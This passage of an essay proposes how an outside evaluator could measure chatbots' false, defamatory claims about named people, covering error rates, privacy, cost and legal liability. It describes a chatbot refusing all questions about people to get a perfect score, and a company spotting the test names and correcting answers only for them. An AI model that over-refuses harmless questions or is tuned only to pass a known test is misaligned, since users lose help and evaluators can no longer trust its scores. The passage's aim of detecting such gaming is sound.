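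Records can't settle every accusation, so the evaluator could publish one error rate that counts only errors confirmed by records and another that also counts accusations participants deny. The true rate probably lies between the two, although records can be wrong too.

A company can also get a perfect score by having its chatbot refuse every question about a named person, though the abstention rate would reveal this. The 85% abstention rate for people about whom almost nothing has been published may still be exactly right, since the chatbot has little true information to give. To detect excessive refusals, the evaluator could also ask harmless questions that participants have answered publicly, such as where a dentist's practice is. If the chatbot refuses those as well, it is too cautious.

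A company might also learn which names are in the test, because every question sends a name to its computers. It could then block those 6,000 names or correct the model's errors about them alone. An outside evaluator can make this harder by mixing the names with thousands of others and recruiting a partly new sample for each release. Comparing the old participants with the new ones would then reveal special treatment. If the chatbot defames 5 in 10,000 of the old participants and 20 in 10,000 of the new ones, the company has probably blocked or corrected answers only about people in the earlier sample, though the counts may be too small to establish this.

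Privacy limits what the evaluator can publish. When a group has only three affected people, a description such as "a nurse in a coastal town falsely accused of poisoning a patient" could identify one of them and spread the accusation further. The report should give counts and broad categories, and the text of the answers should be shared only with the participants and whoever has to fix the errors. An outside evaluator could also keep participants' names separate from the results, as the credit report study did.

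The cost would be moderate. At the credit study's response rate, recruiting 6,000 people would take about 170,000 letters and cost about $470,000, assuming $1 per letter and $50 per participant. The 240,000 answers to neutral and leading questions would add $12,000 at five cents each. Staff, record checks and the panel would cost more. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks to look for misaligned behaviour in Astra, so tests on this scale are not unusual for a large company, though recruiting people would be new. A university team or a small developer could start with a few hundred participants at high risk, which would reveal the kinds of error a chatbot makes but not the rate for the whole population.

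Companies may be more worried about legal liability. Once a company knows that its chatbot has falsely accused 33 people, it can no longer claim ignorance if one of them sues. A company that never tests still can, which helps it at least where liability depends on what it knew. Regulators could remove this advantage by requiring companies to test, or courts could treat a failure to test as negligence. Publishing only totals would not protect a company, because a court could order it to hand over the details.

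OpenAI measured GPT-5.2's factual errors with search on and reasoning effort at the maximum, so users with other settings may get different results.

The evaluator should test both the model alone and the finished product, and publish how the results differ for individuals. Suppose the model alone makes severe errors about 45 participants and the product makes them about 33, with 24 people in both groups. The product's search and filters have then protected 21 people but exposed nine others to severe errors, perhaps because a search found a namesake's conviction. If the report gave only the two totals, readers would see that 12 fewer people were harmed, but not that the product harmed nine people whom the model alone did not.
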